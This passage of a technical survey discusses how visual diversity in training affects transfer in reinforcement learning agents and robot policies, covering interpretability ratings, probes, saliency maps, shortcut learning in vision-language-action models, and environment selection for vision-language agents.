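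Hilton and colleagues proposed the *diversity hypothesis* to explain the pattern. It holds that interpretable features usually form at a given level of abstraction (patches of colour, whole objects or the rules of the game) if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun's generator rearranges objects, and the interpretable features were object detectors. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorized arrangements of colours. Its rules are also few and simple, and the later layers contained mixtures of objects that were hard to interpret.

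The researchers consider the hypothesis "highly unproven" and their results mainly illustrative. The ratings were subjective, and one network trained on 100 levels received 52.5% from one researcher and 8.75% from the other. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on from how smoothly the critic's estimate rose. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which introduces selection bias.

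Another problem is that the raters marked a feature down if background objects affected the critic's estimate. A network that relied on the background would therefore score low on interpretability by definition, so part of the link between interpretability and transfer comes from the rating criterion itself. This is partly useful for studying spurious features, because the ratings suggest that the critic depends less on backgrounds after training on more levels. They are weaker evidence about the policy, since recognising a level can help a critic estimate value even when it doesn't help the policy choose actions.

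One of their experiments also fits the hypothesis poorly. To make the low-level visual patterns more diverse, they retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork for the game's objects, and separately tried adding noise to the images. They used an optimisation method to generate images that strongly activate a chosen part of the network. With image classifiers, this method produces recognisable patterns, but with the CoinRun agent it still produced only clouds of colour. They suggest that diversity may have to be judged by what the task requires, since the agent can play CoinRun by recognising small groups of pixels. No later study appears to have tested the hypothesis by repeating the ratings with different numbers of levels.

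### Probing for the background and the latent state

A *probe* replaces the human rater with a small network, which researchers train to predict some fact from another network's representation. Wang and colleagues applied two probes to agents that had trained with two background videos. They compared CRESP and CRESP-T with DrQ and with agents trained to predict rewards, transitions or both. The procedure had four steps:

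1. Collect 100,000 transitions from 800 episodes, played in front of 20 videos that were not used in training. Record which video is playing and the latent state.
2. Pass the images through a trained encoder to obtain their representations.
3. Train a three-layer network on 80,000 of the transitions to identify the video from the representation, then measure its error on the other 20,000.
4. Train another three-layer network in the same way to recover the latent state.

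The error measure is *cross-entropy*, which is low when the probe gives the correct answer a high probability. A probe that considers all 20 videos equally likely has a cross-entropy of log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. If the videos are equally common,

information about the video ≥ log₂ 20 − cross-entropy

so an error of 1 bit would mean that the representation holds at least 3.3 bits of information about the video. Low error on the first probe therefore indicates more irrelevant information, and low error on the second indicates more relevant information. A high error is weaker evidence, because a larger probe might find information that a three-layer network misses.

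CRESP and CRESP-T kept the least information about the video and the most about the latent state. Plain reward prediction kept more information about the latent state than the two objectives that included transition prediction, but almost exactly as much about the video.

If the representations of both kinds of agent contain the same amount of background information, its presence can't explain why transition prediction hurts transfer. Transition prediction may instead hurt transfer by leaving less room for the latent state, which would fit the second probe. This conclusion is tentative because each method had only three runs.

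How Wang and colleagues split the data may also have affected the first probe. Episodes average 125 transitions, so if they chose the 80,000 at random, nearly every test image has close neighbours from the same episode in the training data. The probe could then identify some videos from the body's pose, without background information. This would probably inflate the result most for encoders that preserve pose best, so it is unlikely to explain why CRESP seemed to hold the least background information.

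### Encoding and use

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, s for the cart's position and b for the background, and the policy's action is ks, where k is a constant. A probe can recover b perfectly, yet changing b never changes the action. So a successful probe shows that the information is available to the policy, but not that the policy uses it.

Even a representation that encodes only the correct action can reveal the environment. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line, where some levels have more defective parts than others. If 10% of parts are defective in one level and 50% in another, knowing that the correct action is "reject" makes the second level five times as likely as the first. A probe trained to predict the level from the representation would therefore beat chance, even though the agent uses no spurious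 features.

Their Procgen measurements similarly show that a network can transfer better with little change in what it encodes. Altering the training images improved scores on both training and unseen levels but hardly changed how much the policy's representation revealed about the level. The measurements also explain why the policy's representation gained information about value after it was separated from the critic's. The critic had steered the agent toward images that contained more information about value, and the encoder extracted about the same fraction of it as before. Probes can therefore give different results because the agents collected different images. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using one set of recordings.

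Information about the level does often accompany poor transfer, but reducing it does not guarantee better transfer. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) trained a linear probe to identify which of 200 Procgen training levels an image came from. The probe was right 49% of the time, against 0.5% for guessing. Across all 16 games and several methods of choosing training levels, the amount of level information correlated with the generalization gap at 0.6. One method favoured levels that were hard to identify, which reduced the probe's accuracy to 19% and gave the smallest gap. But it also made the agents learn the games less well, and they had the lowest scores on unseen levels.

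To show that a policy uses the background, an experimenter has to change the background while keeping the latent state the same. In a simulator, this means stopping the walker in mid-stride, drawing it in front of two different videos, and comparing

π(a | g(s, x)) with π(a | g(s, x′))

If the action probabilities differ when only the background video changes, the policy responds to the background. Both videos should come from the training set, because an unfamiliar video can disturb the encoder even if the agent never relied on the old one. Running whole episodes with swapped videos would then show whether this response lowers the return.

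Another option is to remove the background information from the representation, as Hilton and colleagues did with the buzzsaw feature, and see whether the actions change. Removing a random part of the same size would show how much of the change is due to general damage. If the actions stay the same, the policy may still use the background through another feature, since deleting one feature did not make the CoinRun agent fully blind to buzzsaws.

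Hilton and colleagues also saw a background affect the critic but not the agent's behaviour. The coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the scenery that happened to appear next to a wall, and the critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step.

### Saliency maps and two-dimensional plots

A saliency map first suggested that *Sonic* agents used the scoreboard, and a masking experiment then tested this. Such tests used to be rare. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims that 11 reinforcement learning papers had based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence.

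One common way to study a trained network is to blur a small region of the image at a time and measure how much the network's output changes. The resulting map shows which pixels the output is sensitive to, but not which object or fact the network has extracted from them. Blurring also creates images that never occur in the game, so the network's response to them may not reflect how it behaves in normal play.

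Atrey and colleagues tested several explanations by changing the game. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a map highlighted a gap in the wall, which seemed to support a popular belief that agents learn to aim at such gaps. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting became weaker or stronger depending on the direction, so it depended on where the gap was as well as on its being a gap.

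Their test with *Amidar*, a maze game, is closer to the *Sonic* case. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, randomised it, kept resetting it to zero, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score's saliency over time stayed nearly the same. The correlations between changes in reward and changes in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The saliency map correctly highlighted the score but could not show how much the agent depended on it. Some of the lost reward may also have come from the new scores being unfamiliar, since an agent never normally starts with 3,000 points.

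These tests cover two games and one training algorithm, so they show that maps can mislead but not how often. Attribution inside the network has a related weakness when two cues always appear together, as coins and long walls do at the end of a CoinRun level. Hilton and colleagues point out that a critic that should raise its estimate by 2% at that point could add 1% for each cue, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. These different attributions produce the same estimates in every ordinary level. The cart example with a single training environment has the same ambiguity.

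Two-dimensional plots of representations are even weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues used t-SNE, which places representations on a plane so that similar ones tend to be close together. With CRESP, images of similar poses landed near one another even when their backgrounds differed. This shows that pose strongly influences the representation, but the representation may still encode the background. If pose changed the representation ten times as much as background did, the points would group by pose, but a probe might still identify every video.

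### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared what visual networks encode after training on different numbers of environments. The closest studies each keep the number fixed. Garcin and colleagues trained on 200 levels per Procgen game, and Keshari used the same number to compare two encoder designs. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines five kinds of CoinRun agent, all trained on 10 levels.

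Garcin and colleagues varied the diversity of the data by changing how much experience PPG draws on when it updates the policy's network to predict value. More of these updates increased the information the network encoded about the level, but scores improved only when the updates used large, varied batches. They attribute the improvement to value information that holds across levels. The variety within each update can therefore matter even when the set of levels stays the same.

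Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, tried to predict transfer from a network's weights, without using its responses to images. They trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and measured each agent's average reward on 500 unseen levels. They then trained a second network to predict that reward from either the weights or summaries such as their mean and variance. In a separate maze experiment, they trained each agent in just one environment to get a wide range of transfer scores, including zero. The agents were small networks without image filters, so it is unclear whether the same signals would appear in a visual agent's encoder.

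## Robots and vision-language agents trained across many scenes

Most robot policies in studies of visual variety learn by imitation. A person guides the arm through a task many times, and training adjusts the policy to match the recorded actions. This training uses no reward or critic, so these studies can show how visual variety affects transfer but can't test explanations that depend on learning from reward.

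### From random textures to a hundred homes

An early way to add variety was to generate it in simulation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network only on simulated images, with random and unrealistic textures on every surface. The textures were unrelated to the objects' positions, so the network could not use them to find the objects. It then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot arm to grasp them among clutter. The network estimated positions but did not choose actions.

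Later researchers varied real rooms. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained policies for tasks such as pouring water on demonstrations from up to 32 places and tested them in places the robot had not seen. Human testers scored each attempt, and the scores were rescaled to a number S between 0 and 1. The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law,

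1 − S ≈ βN^(−α)

where N is the number of training environments, here real places, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each task. If α were 0.5, for example, four times as many places would halve the shortfall. The shortfall is not the generalization gap, because it also includes mistakes the robot would make in a familiar room.

Once each place had enough demonstrations, adding more there helped little. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data in as many places as possible, with a different object in each. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data to train policies for two tasks, and the policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects.

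The robotics company Physical Intelligence ran a similar test with π0.5 (2025), a policy for household chores such as putting dishes in a sink. It trained versions of the policy on mobile-robot demonstrations from different numbers of locations, up to 104, and tested them in other homes. Performance rose with the number of locations. With 104, the policy performed about as well as a comparison model trained with demonstrations from the test homes, so unfamiliar surroundings explained few of the remaining failures. But π0.5 had also trained on data from other robots and on images and text from the web, so the 104 locations were only part of the visual variety it had seen.

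In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the robot did the same task in every room, so recognising the room did not help it choose the task. In large robot datasets, tasks often differ between rooms, so a robot can use the room to predict the task.

### When each scene has its own task

Open X-Embodiment (OXE) is a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used selection of 27 of its sub-datasets. The images within each sub-dataset varied far less than those in ordinary image collections, and the sub-datasets looked very different from one another. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks in OXE overlapped between sub-datasets.

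A policy can then infer the task from the look of the scene and ignore the instruction. Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on OXE in a simulator that imitates two of the sub-datasets. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently reached for a Coke can instead. Picking up the can was a task from the other sub-dataset.

Suppose a robot is trained to move a cup and a book, with every cup demonstration filmed from the left and every book demonstration filmed from the right. The robot can fit this data perfectly either by following the instruction or by choosing the object based on the camera view. Only a test that swaps the pairing, such as asking for the book with the camera on the left, can distinguish the two rules.

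Xing and colleagues measure the strength of such a link with normalized mutual information:

Ī = 2 I(task; view) / (H(task) + H(view))

I is the number of bits that the view reveals about the task, and H is entropy. Ī is 0 when task and view are independent and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks and no views, they prove that

Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of task and view inside each sub-dataset. More variety within the sub-datasets increases C and lowers Ī. The formula assumes that task and view are independent within each sub-dataset.

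Here are four ways to collect the cup and book data:

| Demonstrations | Bits the view reveals about the task | Ī |
|---|---|---|
| Cup from one view, book from another | 1 | 1 |
| Cup from four views, book from four others | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cup from the left, book from the right, and a third object equally often from both | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Cup and book equally often from both views | 0 | 0 |

Ī is half as large in the second row as in the first, but only because the views have more entropy. The view still identifies the task with certainty. Variety within a sub-dataset may make the shortcut harder to learn, since the network has to recognise four views instead of one, but this does not follow from the formula.

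Xing and colleagues give a second formula, meant as an upper limit on Ī for sub-datasets that overlap. The formula gives zero when every task and view occurs in both sub-datasets, but this is wrong as stated. Suppose 90% of the demonstrations in one sub-dataset use the left camera and, independently, 90% involve the cup, while both figures are 10% in the other. Both tasks and both views occur in both sub-datasets, so the formula gives a limit of zero. But in the pooled data, 82% of the left-camera images show the cup task, and Ī is about 0.32. Overlap removes the shortcut completely only if the proportions also match, as in the last row of the table.

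How much the scenes differ may matter too. In a linear model that starts with zero weights, the first update to each weight is proportional to the covariance between that input and the correct action. If the inputs that describe the view differ ten times as much between sub-datasets as those that describe the instruction, the weight on the view initially grows ten times as fast. In OXE, the images differ from one another more than the instructions do, and Xing and colleagues suggest this is one reason policies follow the images.

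### Testing the shortcut with swapped views

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm had to put a bowl on a red plate, and the tasks differed in where the bowl started. The researchers split the tasks into two groups, each with a different range of camera angles. Each task had 200 demonstrations, made by rendering 50 recorded movements from four random angles each. After training, the researchers swapped the two groups' ranges.

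The three trained policies were one that used only images, a small vision-language-action model called MiniVLA, and π0, the predecessor of π0.5. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built on a network that has already learned from images and text. When the camera ranges were narrow and far apart, all three policies relied on the shortcut and never succeeded in the swapped test. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this reliance and eventually led to some successes.

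Widening a range around a fixed centre also brings it closer to the other range, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of distance. The researchers also chose the angles to find the point where behaviour changed, so their results show the direction of the effect but not how strong it would be in ordinary data.

More bowl positions per group helped the two models that take instructions but not the image-only model. Without an instruction, the image-only model has less information about which differences between images matter.

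In an experiment with ten tasks, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, and MiniVLA's success in the swapped test fell to zero. With two viewpoints, each shared by five tasks, the viewpoint provides 1 bit of information about the task, and Ī is 0.46. With ten, it provides all 3.3 bits, and Ī is 1. The second dataset therefore had a stronger shortcut, despite having five times as many viewpoints.

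π0 learned a similar shortcut on a real robot arm after fine-tuning on 20 demonstrations of each of two tasks. One task always appeared from the left camera and the other from the right. With the cameras swapped, the policy succeeded in 20% of attempts. Human raters gave its behaviour a shortcut score of 0.6, where 1 means it clearly did the other task every time.

The researchers then added demonstrations of a third object from both cameras. Success rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to zero, although the first two tasks still had one camera each. This is probably because each view now appeared with two tasks, so the policy had to use the instruction to tell them apart. Generating artificial images of each original task from the other camera instead raised success to 55% and lowered the shortcut score to 0.15. No comparison model received the same number of extra demonstrations from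 a single camera, so some of the gain from the third object may come from the additional data rather than from connecting the views.

Another option is to change which demonstrations a policy learns from. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) includes a bookshelf experiment in which the background colour was correlated with the direction in which the robot pulled a book. Agia's method uses *influence functions* to estimate how much each training demonstration contributed to later successes and failures. A person can then remove harmful demonstrations or add more like the helpful ones. Removal alone can break a correlation between colour and direction only if some demonstrations are exceptions to it. If every light background were paired with one direction and every dark background with the other, any selection that kept both directions would keep the correlation.

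### The same demonstrations, different policies

Whether a policy takes the shortcut depends only partly on the data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several vision-language-action models on the same two LIBERO tasks, each with its own camera angle. In a swapped test, they counted a shortcut whenever the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position. The table shows percentages for the two most different angles, averaged over three training runs.

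| Model | Shortcuts, swapped views | Success, swapped views | Success, training views |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 | 10 | 62 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 17 | 4 | 34 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45 | 4 | 37 |
| MiniVLA | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| π0 | 99 | 0 | 70 |
| π0.5 | 100 | 0 | 66 |

SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and π0.5. SmolVLA-V1 uses an older vision-language network, and SmolVLA-VLM starts without SmolVLA's pretraining on robot actions. Each variant changes one part of the model, and that was enough to change the shortcut rate, although the rates for both variants varied widely between runs.

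A low shortcut rate is not evidence of good transfer. SmolVLA never took the shortcut but still failed in 90% of the swapped tests, apparently because it could not carry out the tasks from the new angle, not because it confused them.

Although π0.5 had been pretrained on varied data, it still learned a shortcut when researchers fine-tuned it on two tasks with one camera angle each. Its performance in new homes is therefore limited evidence that it will avoid shortcuts after further fine-tuning. Visual variety in pretraining may not protect a policy if the smaller fine-tuning dataset ties each task to a particular scene.

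How well a model resists a shortcut also depends on the cue. In a second simulator, Gerigk and colleagues paired a brown background with placing a block on the left and a white one with placing it on the right. SmolVLA-VLM took the shortcut in every test with the backgrounds swapped, compared with 17% of swapped tests in LIBERO. SmolVLA again never took the shortcut, but it succeeded in only 5% of the swapped tests.

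Another experiment tested two cues that agreed with each other. A real robot had to move a cup to the left or right, and during training the cup's colour matched the direction. SmolVLA-V1 took the shortcut in 17.5% of swapped tests. When the left-hand demonstrations also had a blue towel in the background, its rate rose to 100%, and SmolVLA's rose from 0 to 27.5%. The added visual difference between scenes strengthened the shortcut because it was correlated with the task. These figures come from one training run per condition.

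### How the instruction loses influence

To see where the shortcut arises, Gerigk and colleagues compared the network's internal representation h in a swapped test with two averages from training. One, c_task, comes from demonstrations of the instructed task, and the other, c_cue, from demonstrations with the same view as the test. Their *action margin* is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

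where ‖·‖ is distance. A positive margin means that the representation is closer to the task suggested by the view. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, models with larger margins generally took the shortcut more often, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The measure requires no robot movements, since it uses only the first image of each recording.

The researchers then stopped the action-producing part of the network from reading the image, one layer at a time, and did the same for the instruction. In the three models they examined, information from the image shifted the representation toward the wrong task in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction shifted it back in later layers. This correction was weak or absent in the models that relied on the shortcut.

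Their remedy, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features. The classifier learns to do this well, while training changes the image features to make its job harder. The loss is

L = L_action + w L_task

with the direction of the second term reversed when it reaches the image features. The weight w sets how strongly this pressure competes with learning the actions. Because the visual signs of the task keep changing during training, the instruction becomes the more dependable guide.

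In the hardest LIBERO test, scrubbing raised the success rate with swapped views from 10% to 73% for SmolVLA and from 0% to 48% for π0, and neither model used the shortcut afterward. A new probe could still identify the task from the image features, but this information no longer overrode the instruction.

π0.5 improved less. One of its three runs still took the shortcut about 90% of the time, and its average success with the training views fell from 66% to 45%. Gerigk and colleagues also chose w for each model partly by looking at success in the swapped tests. Someone without such tests would have to choose w in another way, and they say that a reliable method does not yet exist. They tried only pairs of tasks, so it is unclear how well scrubbing works with hundreds.

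### Predicting the future without the scene

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, from September 2026, changes what the policy has to predict. Its method, DILL, first trains two video encoders on recordings with altered viewpoints, backgrounds, camera settings and image quality. The task encoder learns to give similar outputs for the same recording with two different looks, while the domain encoder learns to do so for different recordings with the same look. A penalty discourages the two encoders' outputs from carrying the same information.

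The policy then learns two tasks together: choosing actions and predicting the task encoder's outputs for the next few images. These outputs should contain much less of the background than the images do.

The study tested this idea on LIBERO tasks with swapped views. The shortcut score again runs from 0 to 1.

| What the policy learns | Success | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0 | 0.73 |
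| Actions and an ordinary representation of the future | 0 | 0.65 |
| Actions and the task encoder's representation of the future | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| The same, with the look also separated from the current representation | 0.58 | 0.05 |

The second and third versions used the same network design and altered recordings, so the large difference between them comes from the prediction target. This fits the earlier argument about why a model trained to predict whole observations stores the background.

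Predicting the future may not be essential, though. On a real robot, a version of DILL that predicted the task encoder's output for the present instead of the future followed swapped instructions in 83% of tests, compared with 80% for full DILL and 30% for a policy trained on actions alone. Neither version relied on the shortcut. Full DILL did about 5 points better under other visual changes, but the reported uncertainty was about as large. Most of the benefit seems to come from separating the task from visual appearance.

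### Visual changes in LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-Plus measures robustness in a different way. It takes the LIBERO tasks and changes the camera, lighting or background, or adds image noise, without deliberately pairing a cue with the wrong task. The DILL study compared policies that saw only an outside camera and had no training images from LIBERO-Plus. These are some of its success rates, in percent:

| Model | Original | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Average of the four changes |
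|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.5 | 1.8 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 21.2 | 43.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 57.7 |
| Actions only, with altered recordings | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 | 38.2 |
| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |

OpenVLA-OFT lost less than 2 points when the background changed but 85 when the camera moved, so robustness to one visual change does not imply robustness to another. It averaged 73.4% over lighting, background and noise, compared with 69.4% for DILL, so DILL's overall lead depends on the camera test.

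DILL had an advantage there because its encoders had trained on recordings with changed viewpoints. The fairest comparison is with the policy in the fourth row, which trained on the same altered recordings and had nearly the same success on the original tasks. DILL scored 31 points higher on average, so the altered recordings alone do not explain its score.

These results do not show how often the other models relied on a shortcut, because a policy may fail after the camera moves simply by misjudging the bowl's position. The swapped tests can detect a shortcut because they check whether the robot attempts a particular wrong task.

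### Two hundred visual games and puzzles

Some agents built on vision-language models do learn from reward. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026; not the group behind RePo) trained such agents on a pool of 200 visual environments. Each environment is a whole type of task, such as Sudoku, poker or finding a key in a maze. Adding an environment brings new rules as well as new images, so the results provide little evidence about how many backgrounds an agent needs for one task.

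The researchers reserved 30 environments for testing. For each training problem, the model made 16 attempts, and training reinforced the more successful ones. In one experiment, each environment supplied 256 training samples, so the total amount of training grew with the number of environments.

Success in seen environments peaked at 66.3% with 40 training environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. In unseen environments, it peaked at 36.4% with 60 and fell to 23.6% with 160. The CoinRun and Procgen curves show no comparable decline on unseen levels, but each curve covers levels from only one game.

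Zhu and colleagues suspect that the decline occurs because the environments interfere with one another. They calculated the direction in which training on each environment would change the network and found pairs with strongly opposed directions. Training on one environment in such a pair can undo some of what the network learned from the other. Overfitting does not explain the decline well, because an overfitted agent should still do well in the environments it has seen.

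Training one model on several tasks seems to hurt performance more when the observations are images rather than text. The study used six tasks, each with an image version and a text version that had the same rules. With text, one model trained on all six tasks averaged 69.5%, compared with 70.4% for models trained on one task each. With images, training on all six lowered the average from 48.4% to 43.2%.

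### Choosing environments instead of adding them

Zhu and colleagues then selected 30 training environments by the abilities they require. They collected 40 attempts at each environment and used GPT-5 to divide these into steps such as identifying a target or planning a path. The resulting list had 72 core abilities. Their method adds one environment at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of

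gain = new abilities − similarity to those already chosen − conflict with those already chosen

The last term is large if the new environment would change the network in the opposite direction from one already in the set. The method stops when the set covers all the core abilities.

The table shows results in the 30 unseen environments for the smaller of the two main models. "One-step" is the percentage of problems solved in tasks that need a single answer, and "multi-step" is a rescaled return in tasks that need a series of actions.

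| Training environments | Samples from each | One-step | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 | about 45 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| All 170 | 256 | 20.5 | 9.8 |
| 30 chosen at random within categories | 256 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 chosen by ability | 256 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

The selected set did best in both columns, with less than a fifth of the data used in the third row. But much of its advantage over the full pool disappeared when every environment in the pool also had 256 samples. On one-step tasks, its lead shrank from 3.4 points to 0.5. At 256 samples per environment, the full pool also did better than the random set, so adding environments, together with their data, was better than leaving most of them out at random.

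These scores are hard to reconcile with the 36.4% that Zhu and colleagues reported for 60 training environments. They say they used the same 30 unseen environments for all such tests, yet 36.4% is far above both scores for the selected set. If the measures are comparable, training on an ordinary set of 60 environments worked better than training on the carefully chosen 30. Until someone explains this difference, the number of environments at which performance peaks is less certain than the finding that the choice of environments matters.

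Written descriptions were a poor basis for choosing environments, since how similar two tasks sound or look doesn't reliably indicate whether they require the same abilities. When the researchers selected 30 environments whose descriptions differed as much as possible, the agent scored 16.3 and 8.3. When they selected by differences in the environments' program code, it scored 18.6 and 9.9.

The conflict term was particularly important in the multi-step tasks. Without it, the method chose 34 environments and the agent scored 6.8 on those tasks, down from 9.5 before training. The selected set also helped InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, which scored 18.3 and 11.8 with that set and 13.4 and 8.4 with the random one. The researchers did not repeat the selection for this model, so the benefit does not depend entirely on the network used to choose the environments.
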